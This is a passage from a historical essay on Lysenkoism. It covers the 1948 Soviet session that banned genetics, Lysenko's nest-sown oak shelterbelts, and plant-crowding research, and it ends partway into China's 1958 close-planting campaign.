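The police treated checking Lysenko's work as a crime, whoever set the case in motion. In the arrest order, a secret police lieutenant named Ruzin wrote that, on Vavilov's instructions, departments of the plant institute had done "special work" to discredit Lysenko's theories. A department that tested vernalization and found no gain would have fit this description.

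### What the survivors reported

The interrogations also gave the country's leaders false information about plant breeding. In July 1937 one of Vavilov's deputies, A. B. Aleksandrov, confessed that a secret group at the institute had been slowing the work to deprive the country of the varieties it needed. An official who believed the confession would have concluded that breeding took years because of traitors, and that arresting them would speed it up.

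Fear had a similar effect on people who were still free. Suppose twenty station directors each try a useless method on a single plot. With the variation between plots assumed earlier, about five will see a gain of 10 percent or more by chance. If all twenty report honestly, the minister hears of five successes and fifteen failures and drops the method. Now suppose the police have arrested a director who reported a failure. Of the other fourteen who saw no such gain, perhaps nine claim one and five keep quiet. The minister now hears of fourteen successes and no failures, about what he would hear if the method worked.

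The minister might still discover that the directors had lied about their yields, because the extra grain would be missing from the barns. It was harder to catch a breeder who described his wheat accurately but lied about how he had produced it.

Two of Vavilov's former students professed support for Lysenko's biology at the VASKhNIL session of August 1948, which ended with a ban on genetics. Iohann Eichfeld, who had run the Polar Station, had sided with Lysenko. After Vavilov's arrest he became head of the plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers there. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, he understood well what genetics contributed to breeding, but he told the session that he used Lysenko's methods. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat. He told the session that his work rested on Michurinist biology, although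 the details he gave showed that he still relied on Vavilov's science.

It is hard to blame Luk'ianenko, because his wheat was good and calling it Michurinist probably helped him go on breeding. But each good harvest then counted as evidence for Lysenko, who had contributed nothing to the wheat, while genetics got no credit for one of its successes. Even a minister with accurate yield figures could have concluded that the country should train more Michurinists.

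An experienced breeder could praise Lysenko in a speech and then go back to crossing plants, but someone who had just joined a station might believe the speech. When Vavilov toured the stations in 1939, he found that young workers especially had given up crossing for grafting.

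## The August 1948 session that banned genetics

Soviet schools and universities continued to teach genetics after Vavilov's arrest, and laboratories continued to research it. After the war, biologists again criticized Lysenko in public, and he lost influence for about three years, until the state made his doctrine compulsory in the first week of August 1948.

### Criticism after the war

In July 1945 the physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's younger brother, became president of the Academy of Sciences, which was separate from VASKhNIL. Zhores Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, writes that scientists took this as a sign that the persecution of geneticists was over. In December the academy's leaders protested against Lysenko's election to its governing board because his scientific reputation was poor. Plant breeders and other biologists wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee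 to complain that he could not bear criticism and wanted officials to deal with his opponents.

In 1947 the main Soviet philosophy journal published an article against Lysenko. He drew more criticism that year by denying, in the popular paper *Literaturnaia gazeta* on 4 November, that plants of one species compete with each other. Four biologists, among them the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen and the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, replied on 29 November. Speakers from several branches of biology criticized Lysenko's views at conferences at Moscow State University that month and in February 1948.

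### Stalin's wheat

Lysenko was meanwhile growing branching wheat from seed that Stalin had given him. An ordinary ear of wheat is a single spike, but in branching wheat the spike has side branches that carry their own grain, which makes the ear strikingly large. Stalin received some sheaves of it from Georgia in 1946 and was impressed. On 30 December he called Lysenko to the Kremlin and handed him the seed.

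The ancient Egyptians knew this wheat, and earlier attempts to make it a Soviet farm crop had failed. According to Medvedev, it needed rich soil, had to be sown thinly, was prone to disease and had too little gluten for bread. Large ears also do not guarantee a large harvest. If each plant bears three times as much grain but needs three times as much room, the field yields the same amount.

Borinskaya and colleagues report that Lysenko knew of the failures and promised to overcome them in two or three years by "retraining" the plants. He told Stalin to expect 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual 700 to 800. Even in exceptionally good conditions, common wheat gave only 2,000. Medvedev gives the promise as an equally impossible 10,000 kilograms in 1948, with 100,000 hectares planted with the new wheat by 1951.

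The two accounts also differ on how much seed Stalin gave Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues say 200 grams, enough to sow about 13 square metres at 150 kilograms per hectare. Medvedev describes a sack and adds that Lysenko quickly obtained many more from Georgia. Lysenko must have obtained more seed, because he planted trials in several regions the next spring. He began praising the wheat in newspapers and magazines well before the harvest, mentioning Stalin's personal interest.

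On 27 October 1947 Lysenko reported the results to Stalin. The wheat had yielded 500 kilograms per hectare at Odessa, half the average for the region. At Omsk, in Siberia, frost had killed all of it. At his own station near Moscow, yields ranged from 400 to 3,000 kilograms. Because yields varied so widely on one farm, the best plot was a poor guide to what a collective farm could expect.

Stalin answered four days later. He scolded Lysenko for choosing test sites for his own convenience rather than for the wheat's needs, since Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, and he recommended Kiev or western Ukraine. This was reasonable advice for a southern plant. But Stalin did not ask how ordinary wheat had done on the same land, and he treated the failures as a reason to try again somewhere else. In November he had Lysenko's report sent to the whole Politburo, the party's ruling committee.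 Lysenko sowed more of the wheat in 1948, and it failed again, but this time newspapers did not report on it. The city of Stavropol still put up a statue of the two men in 1952, in which Stalin holds a branching ear of the wheat.

Lysenko wrote to Stalin partly about wheat, but he used most of the letter to seek protection from geneticists, whom he called Mendelists, Morganists and Weismannists. Gregor Mendel had worked out the rules of inheritance by crossing peas, Thomas Hunt Morgan had located genes on the chromosomes of fruit flies, and August Weismann had argued that changes to the body do not reach the reproductive cells. Lysenko told Stalin that their science was useless to farmers and served racism and eugenics, and he asked for administrative measures against it in research and teaching. Stalin replied that Michurin's was the only scientific view of biology and that people who denied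 the inheritance of acquired characteristics did not deserve discussion, and he promised the party's support. Lysenko's article in *Literaturnaia gazeta* appeared four days after the date on Stalin's reply.

### Yuri Zhdanov's lecture

Few people knew what Stalin had written, and some senior officials still thought Lysenko could be brought down. On 10 April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, a young chemist who headed the Central Committee's science department, lectured to party officials on disputes in Darwinism. He accused Lysenko of misusing Michurin's methods and trying to suppress every other approach. Zhdanov presented these as his own opinions, but his father, Andrei, ranked second in the party after Stalin, and officials from the provinces would naturally take such a lecture as an instruction. Dmitrii Shepilov, a senior propaganda official who had approved the text, recalled in his memoirs that scientists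 around the world, even those friendly to the Soviet Union, regarded Lysenko's theories as a joke.

Lysenko got hold of the lecture and complained to Stalin on 17 April. After a month without an answer, he offered the agriculture minister his resignation as president of VASKhNIL.

Stalin took up the matter at the end of May. According to Shepilov, Stalin told the Politburo that they must support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists". A minister at a meeting on 31 May wrote in his diary that Stalin had said there was no room in the party for personal opinions. Stalin also admitted that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and needed supervision. Andrei Zhdanov began preparing a party resolution on biology, to be adopted at a meeting called by his department. Stalin decided instead that Lysenko himself would deliver the report to an audience of scientists.

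Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was bound to prevail, contrary to the common belief that the geneticists nearly won. They think the Cold War made anyone with Western friends suspect, and Stalin needed someone to blame for the postwar famine, which had killed about 2 million people. Stalin's letter of October 1947 supports their view, but he had not yet made his decision public or binding. In May 1948 Lysenko was still unsure enough of Stalin's decision to offer his resignation, and until August biologists could contradict Lysenko in lectures and keep their jobs.

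### The session

The session opened in Moscow on the evening of 31 July 1948. According to the official verbatim record, about 700 people attended, including agronomists, livestock specialists, machinery experts and economists as well as biologists. Forty-seven full members of VASKhNIL took part. The government had just appointed 35 new ones, so Lysenko did not have to rely on the votes of the old members.

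Lysenko gave the main report, which Stalin had edited. He argued that heredity belonged to the whole living body and that the idea of a special hereditary substance was reactionary mysticism. The next day the participants visited his experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie to see the branching wheat.

Of the 56 people who spoke in the debate, eight defended genetics. The first was Iosif Rapoport, who spoke on the evening of 2 August. He used chemicals to cause mutations, which gave breeders new variation to select from, and he told the meeting that biology was close to discovering what genes were. The other seven spoke on or after 4 August, when *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, printed Lysenko's report. Its publication there should have warned them of the danger. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. Anton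 Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist, and Sos Alikhanian warned that a ban would harm agriculture. Even they did not attack Lysenko's supposed achievements and asked only to be allowed to continue their work alongside his. Most of the other 48 speakers praised him, and some of his supporters called the geneticists "fly breeders" and their subject an anti-people science.

The botanist Petr Zhukovskii had promised to change his mind if Lysenko could show him a graft that altered heredity. Lysenko responded in his closing speech, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). He had grafted a tomato with deeply cut leaves and yellow fruit onto one with broad, potato-like leaves and red fruit, then sown seed from the rootstock's red tomatoes. Most of the seedlings resembled the rootstock, but six had cut leaves, and several of those six bore yellow fruit. Zhukovskii suspected that pollen had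 passed between the varieties. Lysenko replied that an ordinary cross would have given cut leaves with red fruit in the first generation.

He was right about the cross, although his argument against Mendel relied on Mendel's own rule of dominance. But a plant with cut leaves and yellow fruit looks just like the variety he had grafted on top, so a few stray seeds of that variety would have produced the same result. To rule this out, he would have had to handle seed from ungrafted plants in the same way and sow it alongside. He didn't mention doing this, or say how many seedlings he had grown in all.

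His answer about the geneticists' wheat varieties was better. He said that several well-known ones came from selecting the best plants in old local varieties, a method older than Mendel. He asked from the platform whether one of them, Lutescens 062, had already been present in the local wheat, and someone called out that it certainly had. He then claimed that American farmers had no use for genetics, although Vavilov had told him in 1939 about their hybrid maize.

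Lysenko also objected to the role of chance in genetics. Geneticists used probabilities to describe mutations and the sorting of chromosomes, and he thought such a science could not guide a planned economy. "Science is the enemy of chance," he told the hall, to loud applause. A breeder who accepted this would have had no reason to ask whether a good harvest from one plot was due to luck.

Lysenko's arguments hardly mattered by the time he made them on 7 August, because he had begun the speech by answering a note from someone asking where the party stood. "The Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it," he said, and the audience rose and applauded. Medvedev says that the committee had neither examined nor approved the report, and that Stalin had told Lysenko to say it had.

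That morning's *Pravda* carried a letter of repentance from Yuri Zhdanov. Three of the eight defenders of genetics then asked for the floor. Zhukovskii described a sleepless night, promised to fight for Michurinist biology, and insisted that he had decided to do so before he knew of Zhdanov's letter. While recanting, he said he still believed in competition within a species. Alikhanian said he would rid his work of the old views and remake his students and colleagues as well, which he expected to be painful. The biologist Il'ia Poliakov called it unserious for a scientist to rebuild his views in an emergency, then urged all Soviet biologists to reach the conclusions he had reached.

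Zhebrak recanted in a letter to *Pravda*, writing that as a party member he could not keep views that the Central Committee had recognized as wrong. His letter suggests that the week's arguments had little to do with his change of position. *Pravda* had already denounced him in 1947, according to Time's *Dear Teacher*, for telling readers of the American journal *Science* that many Russian geneticists still accepted Mendel's laws. Of the eight, only Rapoport never admitted any "mistakes". The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

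### From resolution to dismissal

The session ended with a unanimous vote for a resolution that called for rebuilding biological research and revising what universities taught. The party began carrying this out at the leading colleges two days later, on 9 August. It replaced Vasilii Nemchinov, the statistician who headed Moscow's main agricultural academy and had spoken up for genetics, with Vsevolod Stoletov, a supporter of Lysenko. Lysenko took over the academy's genetics department. Zhebrak and Konstantinov, the critic of vernalization, lost their posts there. At Moscow State University, Prezent became head of the biology faculty, and Schmalhausen lost his chair.

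On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, extended the purge to the whole country. He ordered the dismissal of staff who had fought against Michurinists and failed to educate students in Michurinist biology, and told heads of colleges to eliminate the teaching of genetics. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism. Laboratories lost their mutant strains, including fruit fly stocks that geneticists had bred and catalogued over many years. Any mutation that existed in only one stock was lost permanently when those flies died.

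The biologist Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948 alone, including 66 professors. He estimated that several thousand people in total lost their jobs, were demoted or had to give up leading positions. Sabinin, who had signed the reply to Lysenko the previous November, killed himself. So did Konstantin Murashinskii, a fungi expert based in Omsk, who refused to accept the session's results and faced a charge of fascism.

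Sergei Vavilov had to lead the Academy of Sciences through the same change. In late August he declared Lysenko's ideas correct and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology". He wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." In return, the party let him conduct the purge internally, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

The terror of the 1930s had killed or silenced many of the people who could test Lysenko's claims, but it had not obliged the rest to teach those claims as true. Konstantinov could publish his field results in 1935, and as late as 1939 Vavilov could ask for exact trials before stations adopted a method. After August 1948, the inheritance of acquired characteristics was part of a curriculum that a minister had ordered, and no experiment could correct the doctrine unless the party leadership first changed its mind. If a lecturer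 had chilled winter wheat, grown its offspring and correctly found that they needed chilling too, reporting the result would have been disobedience, and his rector had instructions to remove people who disobeyed in this way.

### Other sciences

Almost every country in the Soviet bloc soon required schools or universities to teach Michurinist biology, though East German biologists largely ignored it. Within the Soviet Union, party ideologists looked for a figure like Lysenko in each discipline. Meetings in 1950 condemned leading work in physiology, cytology (the study of cells) and microbiology. They honoured Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form out of shapeless living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses could turn into bacteria and back.

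Siegelbaum counts five scientific disputes that the party settled between 1947 and 1951, in philosophy, biology, linguistics, physiology and political economy. In every case the experts knew the ritual of criticism and confession but could not predict which side the party would choose. He finds the results outside biology less clear-cut, and harder to describe as ideology defeating true science.

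Ideologists also planned a meeting against quantum physics and relativity. Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Stalin wanted an atomic bomb, and one based on bad physics would have visibly failed at its first test. Lysenko's promises never faced such a test, because he could blame a poor harvest on the weather, the soil or the people who sowed the seed.

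## Tree belts sown in clusters, 1948 to 1953

In October 1948, less than three months after the session that banned genetics, the Soviet leadership adopted a plan to shelter the southern steppe with belts of trees. Lysenko soon had charge of the sowing method. He told planters to put acorns in tight clusters, because he believed that plants of the same species do not compete for light, water and nutrients.

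### Plants that die for their neighbours

Lysenko attacked the idea of competition within a species in a November 1945 lecture to workers from state breeding stations, and again in a 1947 newspaper article for the general public. Maxim Vinarski (2024), in *Trofim Lysenko's "New Doctrine of the Species"*, counts the denial of such competition among the few more or less original parts of Lysenko's biology. But Lysenko had a forerunner he never mentioned, the nineteenth-century radical writer Nikolai Chernyshevskii, who thought that struggle of any kind could only disorganize nature.

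Lysenko knew that most seedlings in a dense patch die. Foresters call this self-thinning and attribute it to competition, in which the taller seedlings shade the others and take their water. Lysenko claimed that the weak seedlings died for the good of the group, making room before crowding could do any harm. He also claimed that, while they lived, they helped the rest by covering the ground and keeping out grass and weeds, which he considered the young tree's real enemies. He later compared the members of a species to the organs of one body, and he proposed a "single law" under which every organ, process and habit of a living thing serves to increase the numbers of its species.

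This explanation is hard to reconcile with natural selection. A seedling that dies to help its neighbours leaves no acorns, while one that survives may leave thousands, so a tendency to die for neighbours should disappear over the generations. Such a tendency can evolve among close relatives, which share many alleles, but planters used acorns from whatever trees had supplied the sack, so the seedlings in a cluster were not necessarily closely related.

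Lysenko also held that overcrowding "was not, is not and cannot be" a feature of nature, except by chance, on small areas and for a short time. Planters who followed his instructions deliberately created small overcrowded areas. As Vinarski points out, Lysenko admitted that living things could in principle multiply geometrically and claimed only that they had no opportunity to do so in nature, which is close to the view he was attacking.

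That view belonged to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food. Charles Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and saw that, if more creatures are born than can survive, favourable variations will tend to be preserved. Lysenko addressed Malthus's influence on Darwin in his report to the August session, which appeared in English as *Soviet Biology* (1950). He called Malthus's ideas reactionary and cited a passage by Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator. Engels had complained that Darwin's struggle for existence transferred the competition of bourgeois economics, together with Malthus's theory, from society to nature, and that other people then applied it back to history as an eternal law of human society. Lysenko concluded that the idea of struggle within species was an error that Soviet biologists had no excuse for keeping. In his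 writing on species, he added that Darwinists had been "forced to invent" it to explain the gaps between one species and the next.

Where Darwin found an idea has no bearing on whether two oaks growing a few inches apart draw on the same water. Engels did have a fair point, though, about people who use biology to justify poverty.

The political argument still limited what Lysenko's opponents could write. Medvedev attributes the revival of debate after 1945 mainly to the conflict between Lysenko's new theory and Darwin's. According to Vinarski, defending Malthus was a "red line" that no Soviet biologist could cross, whatever he thought of Lysenko. The four biologists who answered Lysenko in November 1947 therefore had to defend Darwin without defending Malthus. They argued that members of the same plant or animal species do compete, but that one could accept this without applying it to human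 society.

Soviet experiments supported them. In the 1920s the botanist Vladimir Sukachev grew several strains of dandelion, spacing some plants closely and others widely. Far more plants died in the crowded plots, and which strain survived best depended on the spacing.

Lysenko may have adopted cluster sowing before the theory he used to justify it. He had already promoted the method for kok-saghyz, a dandelion that the Soviet Union grew for rubber. The historian Aleksei Kouprianov, whom Vinarski cites, suggests that cluster sowing gave Lysenko one more reason to deny competition within a species.

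### A forest across the steppe

Mazurov and Slipenchuk (2021), in *Legacy of the great plan of environment transformation in Russia*, describe the plan as a reaction to the severe drought of 1946, designed to run from 1949 to 1965. On the open steppe, hot dry winds can shrivel a crop within days. A belt of trees slows the wind over the fields behind it and catches snow, which soaks into the ground when it melts. The plan's central idea came from respectable research and owed nothing to Lysenko. In 1893 the agronomist Aleksandr Izmail'skii argued that ploughing was drying out the steppe, and that soil moisture depended more on the surface of the land than on rainfall. The soil scientist Vasilii Dokuchaev planted trial belts in the same decade.

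The Great Stalin Plan for the Transformation of Nature, as it was officially called, was new in its scale. The historian Paul Josephson writes that foresters approved the planting of 70,000 kilometres of shelterbelts, each 30 to 100 metres wide, and that the plan might also involve 45,000 ponds and reservoirs. The belts would circle the equator almost twice and cover between 210,000 and 700,000 hectares. Including gullies, sands and other land, the planting target was about 5.7 million hectares. Dmitri Shostakovich, who needed to regain official favour, wrote an oratorio praising the plan.

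Lysenko prescribed sowing oak, the main tree of the belts, in what he called nests. A planter made several small holes in a patch about a metre across and put a few acorns in each, around thirty per nest. The nests lay a few metres apart, and the farm sowed grain or another crop between them. Lysenko expected this crop to hold back the weeds until the oaks could shade them out.

Foresters had sown trees in clusters before, for sensible reasons. Extra acorns help when mice and frost are likely to destroy most of them, and the outer seedlings in a cluster may shelter those in the middle. Lysenko presented this ordinary technique as an application of Michurinist biology, supposedly based on struggle between species and mutual aid within them. He also promised that it would save labour, because the clusters were supposed to thin and weed themselves.

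Foresters who knew the steppe had good reason to object. Young trees there lack water above all, so experienced planters kept the soil around them clear of other vegetation. Rye sown between the nests took water from the same soil. This was a risk even under Lysenko's theory, since he agreed that plants of different species compete. He was betting that the rye would hurt the weeds more than it hurt the oaks. He also contradicted the foresters' own tradition. Georgii Morozov, the most influential Russian forester of the early twentieth century, had taught that the struggle among neighbouring trees shapes every forest.

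Nobody had tested nest sowing in the steppe for long enough to know whether it worked. *Opytnye posevy lesnych polos gnezdovym sposobom* ("Trial sowings of forest belts by the nest method"; Lysenko, 1949), a report to VASKhNIL, appeared in the third issue of the academy's monthly journal that year. Acorns sown after the October decree had not yet been through a summer. The first harvest can disprove a false claim about wheat, but an oak belt takes many years to grow tall enough to shelter a field. In the meantime, an official could truthfully report how many hectares he had sown without knowing how many would become forest.

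### What became of the belts

The publisher of Stephen Brain's *Song of the Forest* (2011), the fullest history of Soviet forestry, describes the results as "abysmal". It blames the order to use Lysenko's methods, but also mentions feuding among government agencies and peasants' lack of interest in the trees. These causes are hard to separate, because trees sown in rows can die on the steppe too, especially if nobody hoes around them. Forestry and farming agencies did not survey the young belts until 1952 and 1953, after planters had followed the instructions for several seasons.

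By then the political climate had begun to change. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Soviet Plan for the Transformation of Nature* dates Stalin's first tolerance of criticism of Lysenko's methods to 1952. Late that year *Botanicheskii zhurnal*, a botany journal edited by Sukachev, published an article by Nikolai Turbin attacking Lysenko's views on species. Vinarski calls it the first public attack on Lysenko since the August session. Turbin called those views the "new doctrine of the species", although Lysenko had used a more modest phrase. Vinarski suspects that the wording was a deliberate hint. Two years earlier Stalin had discredited the linguist Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine of language", and readers could infer that Lysenko was next. Historians of science believe that Stalin personally approved the criticism because he had grown jealous of Lysenko's claim to be the supreme judge in biology.

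Sukachev, who also directed the Academy of Sciences' forest institute, himself argued that plants of one species plainly compete and that nest sowing therefore lacked the scientific foundation Lysenko claimed for it. He had run experiments on crowding and studied forests for decades, so he was hard to dismiss as a mere theorist.

Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors soon dropped the plan and dissolved the agency that ran it, twelve years before the plan was due to end. Lysenko kept defending his theory and answered his critics at a VASKhNIL session in December 1954, though by then the plantings gave his case little support. *Pravda* had printed his 1950 article on species, and journals, brochures and collections reprinted it until 1957. Vinarski estimates that several million copies were printed, more than of any other Russian-language text on biological species.

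The plan as a whole has defenders. Mazurov and Slipenchuk, geographers at Moscow State University, consider it a document of national importance and view its legacy favourably. Brain also finds that the forestry bureaus eventually won many environmental concessions from industry, and that Morozov's teachings came back into favour. Both assessments are compatible with the failure of the nests. A line of mature trees beside a wheat field shows that shelterbelts can grow on the steppe, as Dokuchaev had thought. It supports Lysenko's method only if planters used that method and the trees did at least as well as a nearby belt sown differently.

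The leaders wanted shelter from drought, which trees can partly provide, but they wrongly believed that thirty oaks could share a square metre without harming one another. Plant scientists in other countries were measuring the effect of crowding in those same years.

### The weight of a crowded plant

*Competition among pasture plants. I. Intraspecific competition among annual pasture plants* (Donald, 1951) describes an Australian experiment that followed pasture plants sown at a range of densities. At sowing, doubling the number of seeds doubled the weight of living plant. Competition began in the densest plots shortly after germination and spread to sparser plots as the plants grew. Lysenko's premise that plants of the same species do not compete was therefore true only until the seedlings were large enough to affect their neighbours, and weighing the plants over one growing season was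 enough to show this.

The Japanese ecologists Shinozaki and Kira gave the relationship a simple mathematical form in 1956, in work that Hagihara later extended. Let *w* be the average weight of a plant and *N* the number of plants per square metre. Then

*w* = 1/(*a* + *bN*).

A plant with no neighbours weighs 1/*a*. The constant *b* measures how strongly each additional plant holds back the others. The total weight per square metre is *N* times *w*, or *N*/(*a* + *bN*). At low densities *a* is much larger than *bN*, and the total rises almost in proportion to *N*. At high densities *bN* is much larger than *a*, and the total levels off at 1/*b* because a square metre receives only so much light and holds only so much water and nitrogen. Once leaves and roots have filled the space, extra plants divide the same supply into smaller shares.

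Suppose an invented crop has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.001, with plants weighed in grams. A lone plant weighs 10 grams, and the ceiling is 1,000 grams per square metre. At 100 plants per square metre, each weighs 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5 grams, for a total of 500 grams. At 1,000 plants, each weighs 1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.91 grams, for a total of 909 grams. A planner who had weighed the first field and believed Lysenko would expect the extra plants to do no harm, so he would multiply 5 grams by 1,000 and predict 5,000 grams, more than five times the actual yield.

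Doubling the density again, to 2,000 plants, raises the total by only 43 grams. If each seed weighs 0.04 grams, about right for wheat, the extra 1,000 seeds weigh 40 grams.

The formula describes a stand in which every plant is still alive. In a dense stand, some plants eventually die as the stand grows. In *Self-thinning in overcrowded pure stands under cultivated and natural conditions*, Yoda and colleagues (1963) found that once a stand is full, the average weight of the survivors is roughly proportional to *N* to the power of −3/2.

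Geometry may explain this. If plants keep the same shape as they grow, the ground each one covers increases with the square of its height and its weight with the cube. Once plants cover all the ground, they can grow larger only if some die. If a full stand thins from 32 plants to 8, each survivor can cover four times the area and weigh eight times as much, so the stand's total weight doubles. Real plants change shape as they grow, and ecologists have since disputed the exact exponent, but the general pattern holds from mosses to trees.

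Lysenko had also predicted that seedlings would die, so the deaths were consistent with his explanation. The two explanations differ on how large the survivors should be. If seedlings die early enough to prevent crowding, an oak that survives in a nest should be as big as an oak of the same age that always had room. If they die because of crowding, the survivors have also been short of light and water and should be smaller. In that case, removing the surplus seedlings early should help the ones that remain. Lysenko could have tested this by thinning a randomly chosen half of his nests by hand and leaving the rest alone.

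A forester can lose most of the seedlings, because one good oak per nest would be enough. Crowding can do more damage to grain, because farmers want the seed and have little use for extra straw. *On descriptive and mechanistic models for inter-plant competition*, a chapter on crops and weeds, reports that total plant weight follows the levelling curve over a wide range of densities, and that the yield of a particular organ often does too, but not always. A starved plant may put nearly everything it has into stem and leaves and set little or no seed. Crowded cereals also grow thin stalks that fall over, and the still, damp air between them encourages disease.

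The harvest can fall even as total weight rises. Suppose each plant in the invented crop forms no grain until it weighs 0.5 grams, and then turns half of its weight above that into grain.

| Plants per square metre | Weight per plant (g) | Total plant weight (g) | Total predicted without competition (g) | Grain (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.00 | 500 | 500 | 225 |
| 300 | 2.50 | 750 | 1,500 | 300 |
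| 1,000 | 0.91 | 909 | 5,000 | 205 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 952 | 10,000 | 0 |

The farmer does best with a little under 350 plants. At 1,000, he uses about three times as much seed and harvests nearly a third less grain. At 2,000, the field has its greatest weight of green plants but yields no grain. Real cereals rarely fail so completely, partly because thinning removes some of the surplus plants, but in early summer the densest field could easily look like the best one. Chinese officials applied Lysenko's premise to rice and wheat in 1958.

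## Close planting and deep ploughing in China, 1958 to 1960

In 1958 Chinese officials ordered peasants to plant grain several times more densely than usual and to dig their fields to two or three times the usual depth. The orders were part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of 1958 to 1960 for very rapid growth in industry and farming. Lysenko taught that plants of the same species hardly compete with each other, and planting this densely could work only if that were true. Chinese colleges had taught his biology for several years, but it is less certain that the officials got the idea from him.

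### Michurinist biology in Beijing

Soviet propaganda agencies introduced Michurinist biology to China in 1948, the year of the August session in Moscow. After the communists took power in 1949, the agriculture ministry spread it through translated textbooks, a journal of Soviet farm science and visiting Soviet lecturers. Luo Tianyu, a veteran party member, ran the campaign.

Luo had made his name during the war at Yan'an, the communists' base in the northwest. *Red Revolution, Green Revolution* (Schmalzer, 2016), which spells his name Le Tianyu, describes how he set up a sugar factory there using local beets and handmade equipment. He then attacked the local science academy for teaching from foreign textbooks, and by early 1943 he had won. His own students learned from peasants how to make dyes and medicines from wild plants. The training was sensible for a poor region under blockade, but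 the dispute also taught Luo that he could win a scientific argument by political means.

He tried the same approach at Beijing Agricultural University, where C. C. Li taught genetics, experimental design and biostatistics. Li had translated Lysenko's main book into Chinese, and in the first half of 1949 he told meetings of teachers and students that the doctrine was completely unscientific. *In memory of Prof. C. C. Li* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reports that Lysenko's followers denounced all three of his subjects as bourgeois pseudoscience and that officials banned his courses. Li recalled that nobody was allowed to talk to him. He resigned, left Beijing in March 1950 and later built up genetics at the University of Pittsburgh. Xia and colleagues write that his departure disturbed China's highest leaders, and that the leaders' response may have protected other geneticists for a time.

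Genetics was probably the least important of Li's subjects for what happened in 1958. Li had also been teaching how to lay out plots and how to tell a real gain from chance. An agronomist needs those skills, but not Mendel's laws, to find out whether densely planted rice yields more than sparsely planted rice.

The party criticized Luo for political errors at the university, but in 1952 it gave his doctrine a monopoly and banned "Mendelist-Morganist" biology from teaching, research and publication. The Central Committee expected Michurinist biology to raise harvests during the first Five-Year Plan and saw no practical value in Western genetics.

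### Genetics allowed, critics silenced

The monopoly lasted four years. By 1956 Soviet and East German biologists were attacking Lysenko's ideas, and Chinese leaders had begun to worry that they relied too much on Soviet experts and wasted their own. That August, scientists from both schools met at Qingdao to debate genetics. *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (1993), a thesis about the meeting, credits Mao with prompting it. The party's propaganda department, under Lu Dingyi, decided that scientists should settle scientific disputes among themselves. The party lifted its ban, and Chinese geneticists could work openly while Khrushchev still protected Lysenko in the Soviet Union.

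The following year the party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign against intellectuals and officials who had criticized it. Schmalzer (2019), in *China's Great Leap Famine*, writes that people who doubted the feats expected of the Great Leap risked being labelled "rightist" or "counter-revolutionary", sometimes with deadly results. A biologist could therefore teach Mendel in 1958, but calling a planting order foolish was dangerous.

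Peasants came under similar pressure. In August 1957 the party newspaper *People's Daily* reported that 90 percent of farm members in one county in Shanxi had complained of a grain shortage. After "education and discussion", only 10 percent still thought they lacked grain. The discussions had not increased the supply of grain, but officials in Beijing now had a report suggesting that the shortage was mostly imagined.

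### Eight characters

Mao's advice to farmers was the eight-point charter, a list of eight Chinese characters for soil, fertilizer, water, seeds, close planting, plant protection, management and tools. Schmalzer dates his approval of it to the mid-1950s, though officials promoted it widely only from 1958. She points out that the name recalled eight-character fortune-telling, which was popular in villages.

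Much of the charter was sound. In *Chinese Agriculture in the Second Five-Year Plan Period*, the economist Etsuzo Onoue attributes Japan's rising yields since the late nineteenth century to chemical fertilizer, irrigation and better plant varieties, all of which match points on Mao's list. Controlling pests, weeding on time and making better tools also help almost any farm. Even the two notorious points were reasonable in moderation. Deeper ploughing can break up a hard layer that roots cannot penetrate, and denser planting can fill bare ground.

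A field can support more plants if it receives more nutrients, and Onoue thinks the planners assumed that more fertilizer would be available. But China made very little chemical fertilizer. Even in the early 1960s, Chinese farmers used the equivalent of about 20 kilograms of ammonium sulphate per hectare, against about a tonne in Japan. The government tried to make up the difference with manure and compost, and the reported amount rose from 16 tonnes per hectare in 1957 to 160 in 1958. Early in 1958, between 20 and 30 percent of the rural workforce helped collect material, including river mud, seaweed, soot, household refuse and the earth of old mud walls. Much of the added weight was therefore soil with few nutrients. About three million small workshops also made "native chemical fertilizer", mostly from urine, ash and earth.

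The charter was easy to exaggerate because single characters such as "soil" and "dense" gave no figures and so set no upper limit. Officials in 1958 took "soil" to mean mainly deep ploughing. A county secretary would have struggled to prove that his fields were better managed than his neighbour's, but he could easily report that he had dug deeper or planted more seedlings. Onoue finds that Chinese farms had already tried these methods repeatedly during the first Five-Year Plan. Officials pushed them further in 1958.

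The people's communes gave officials the power to impose close planting and deep ploughing. Jones and Poleman report in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China* (1962) that some 26,000 communes contained 98 percent of peasant households by the end of October 1958. Commune leaders took over private garden plots and moved workers between fields, canals and iron furnaces as they chose. A peasant who disagreed with an order no longer had his own land to farm differently, so his neighbours could not compare his crop with the commune's.

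### Ten times as many plants

According to Onoue, farms planted crops several times as densely as before, and in some cases ten times as densely. They did this in both ordinary and experimental fields. Officials said the experimental fields were yielding dozens of times the normal harvest, but no measured yields from comparable plots support that claim.

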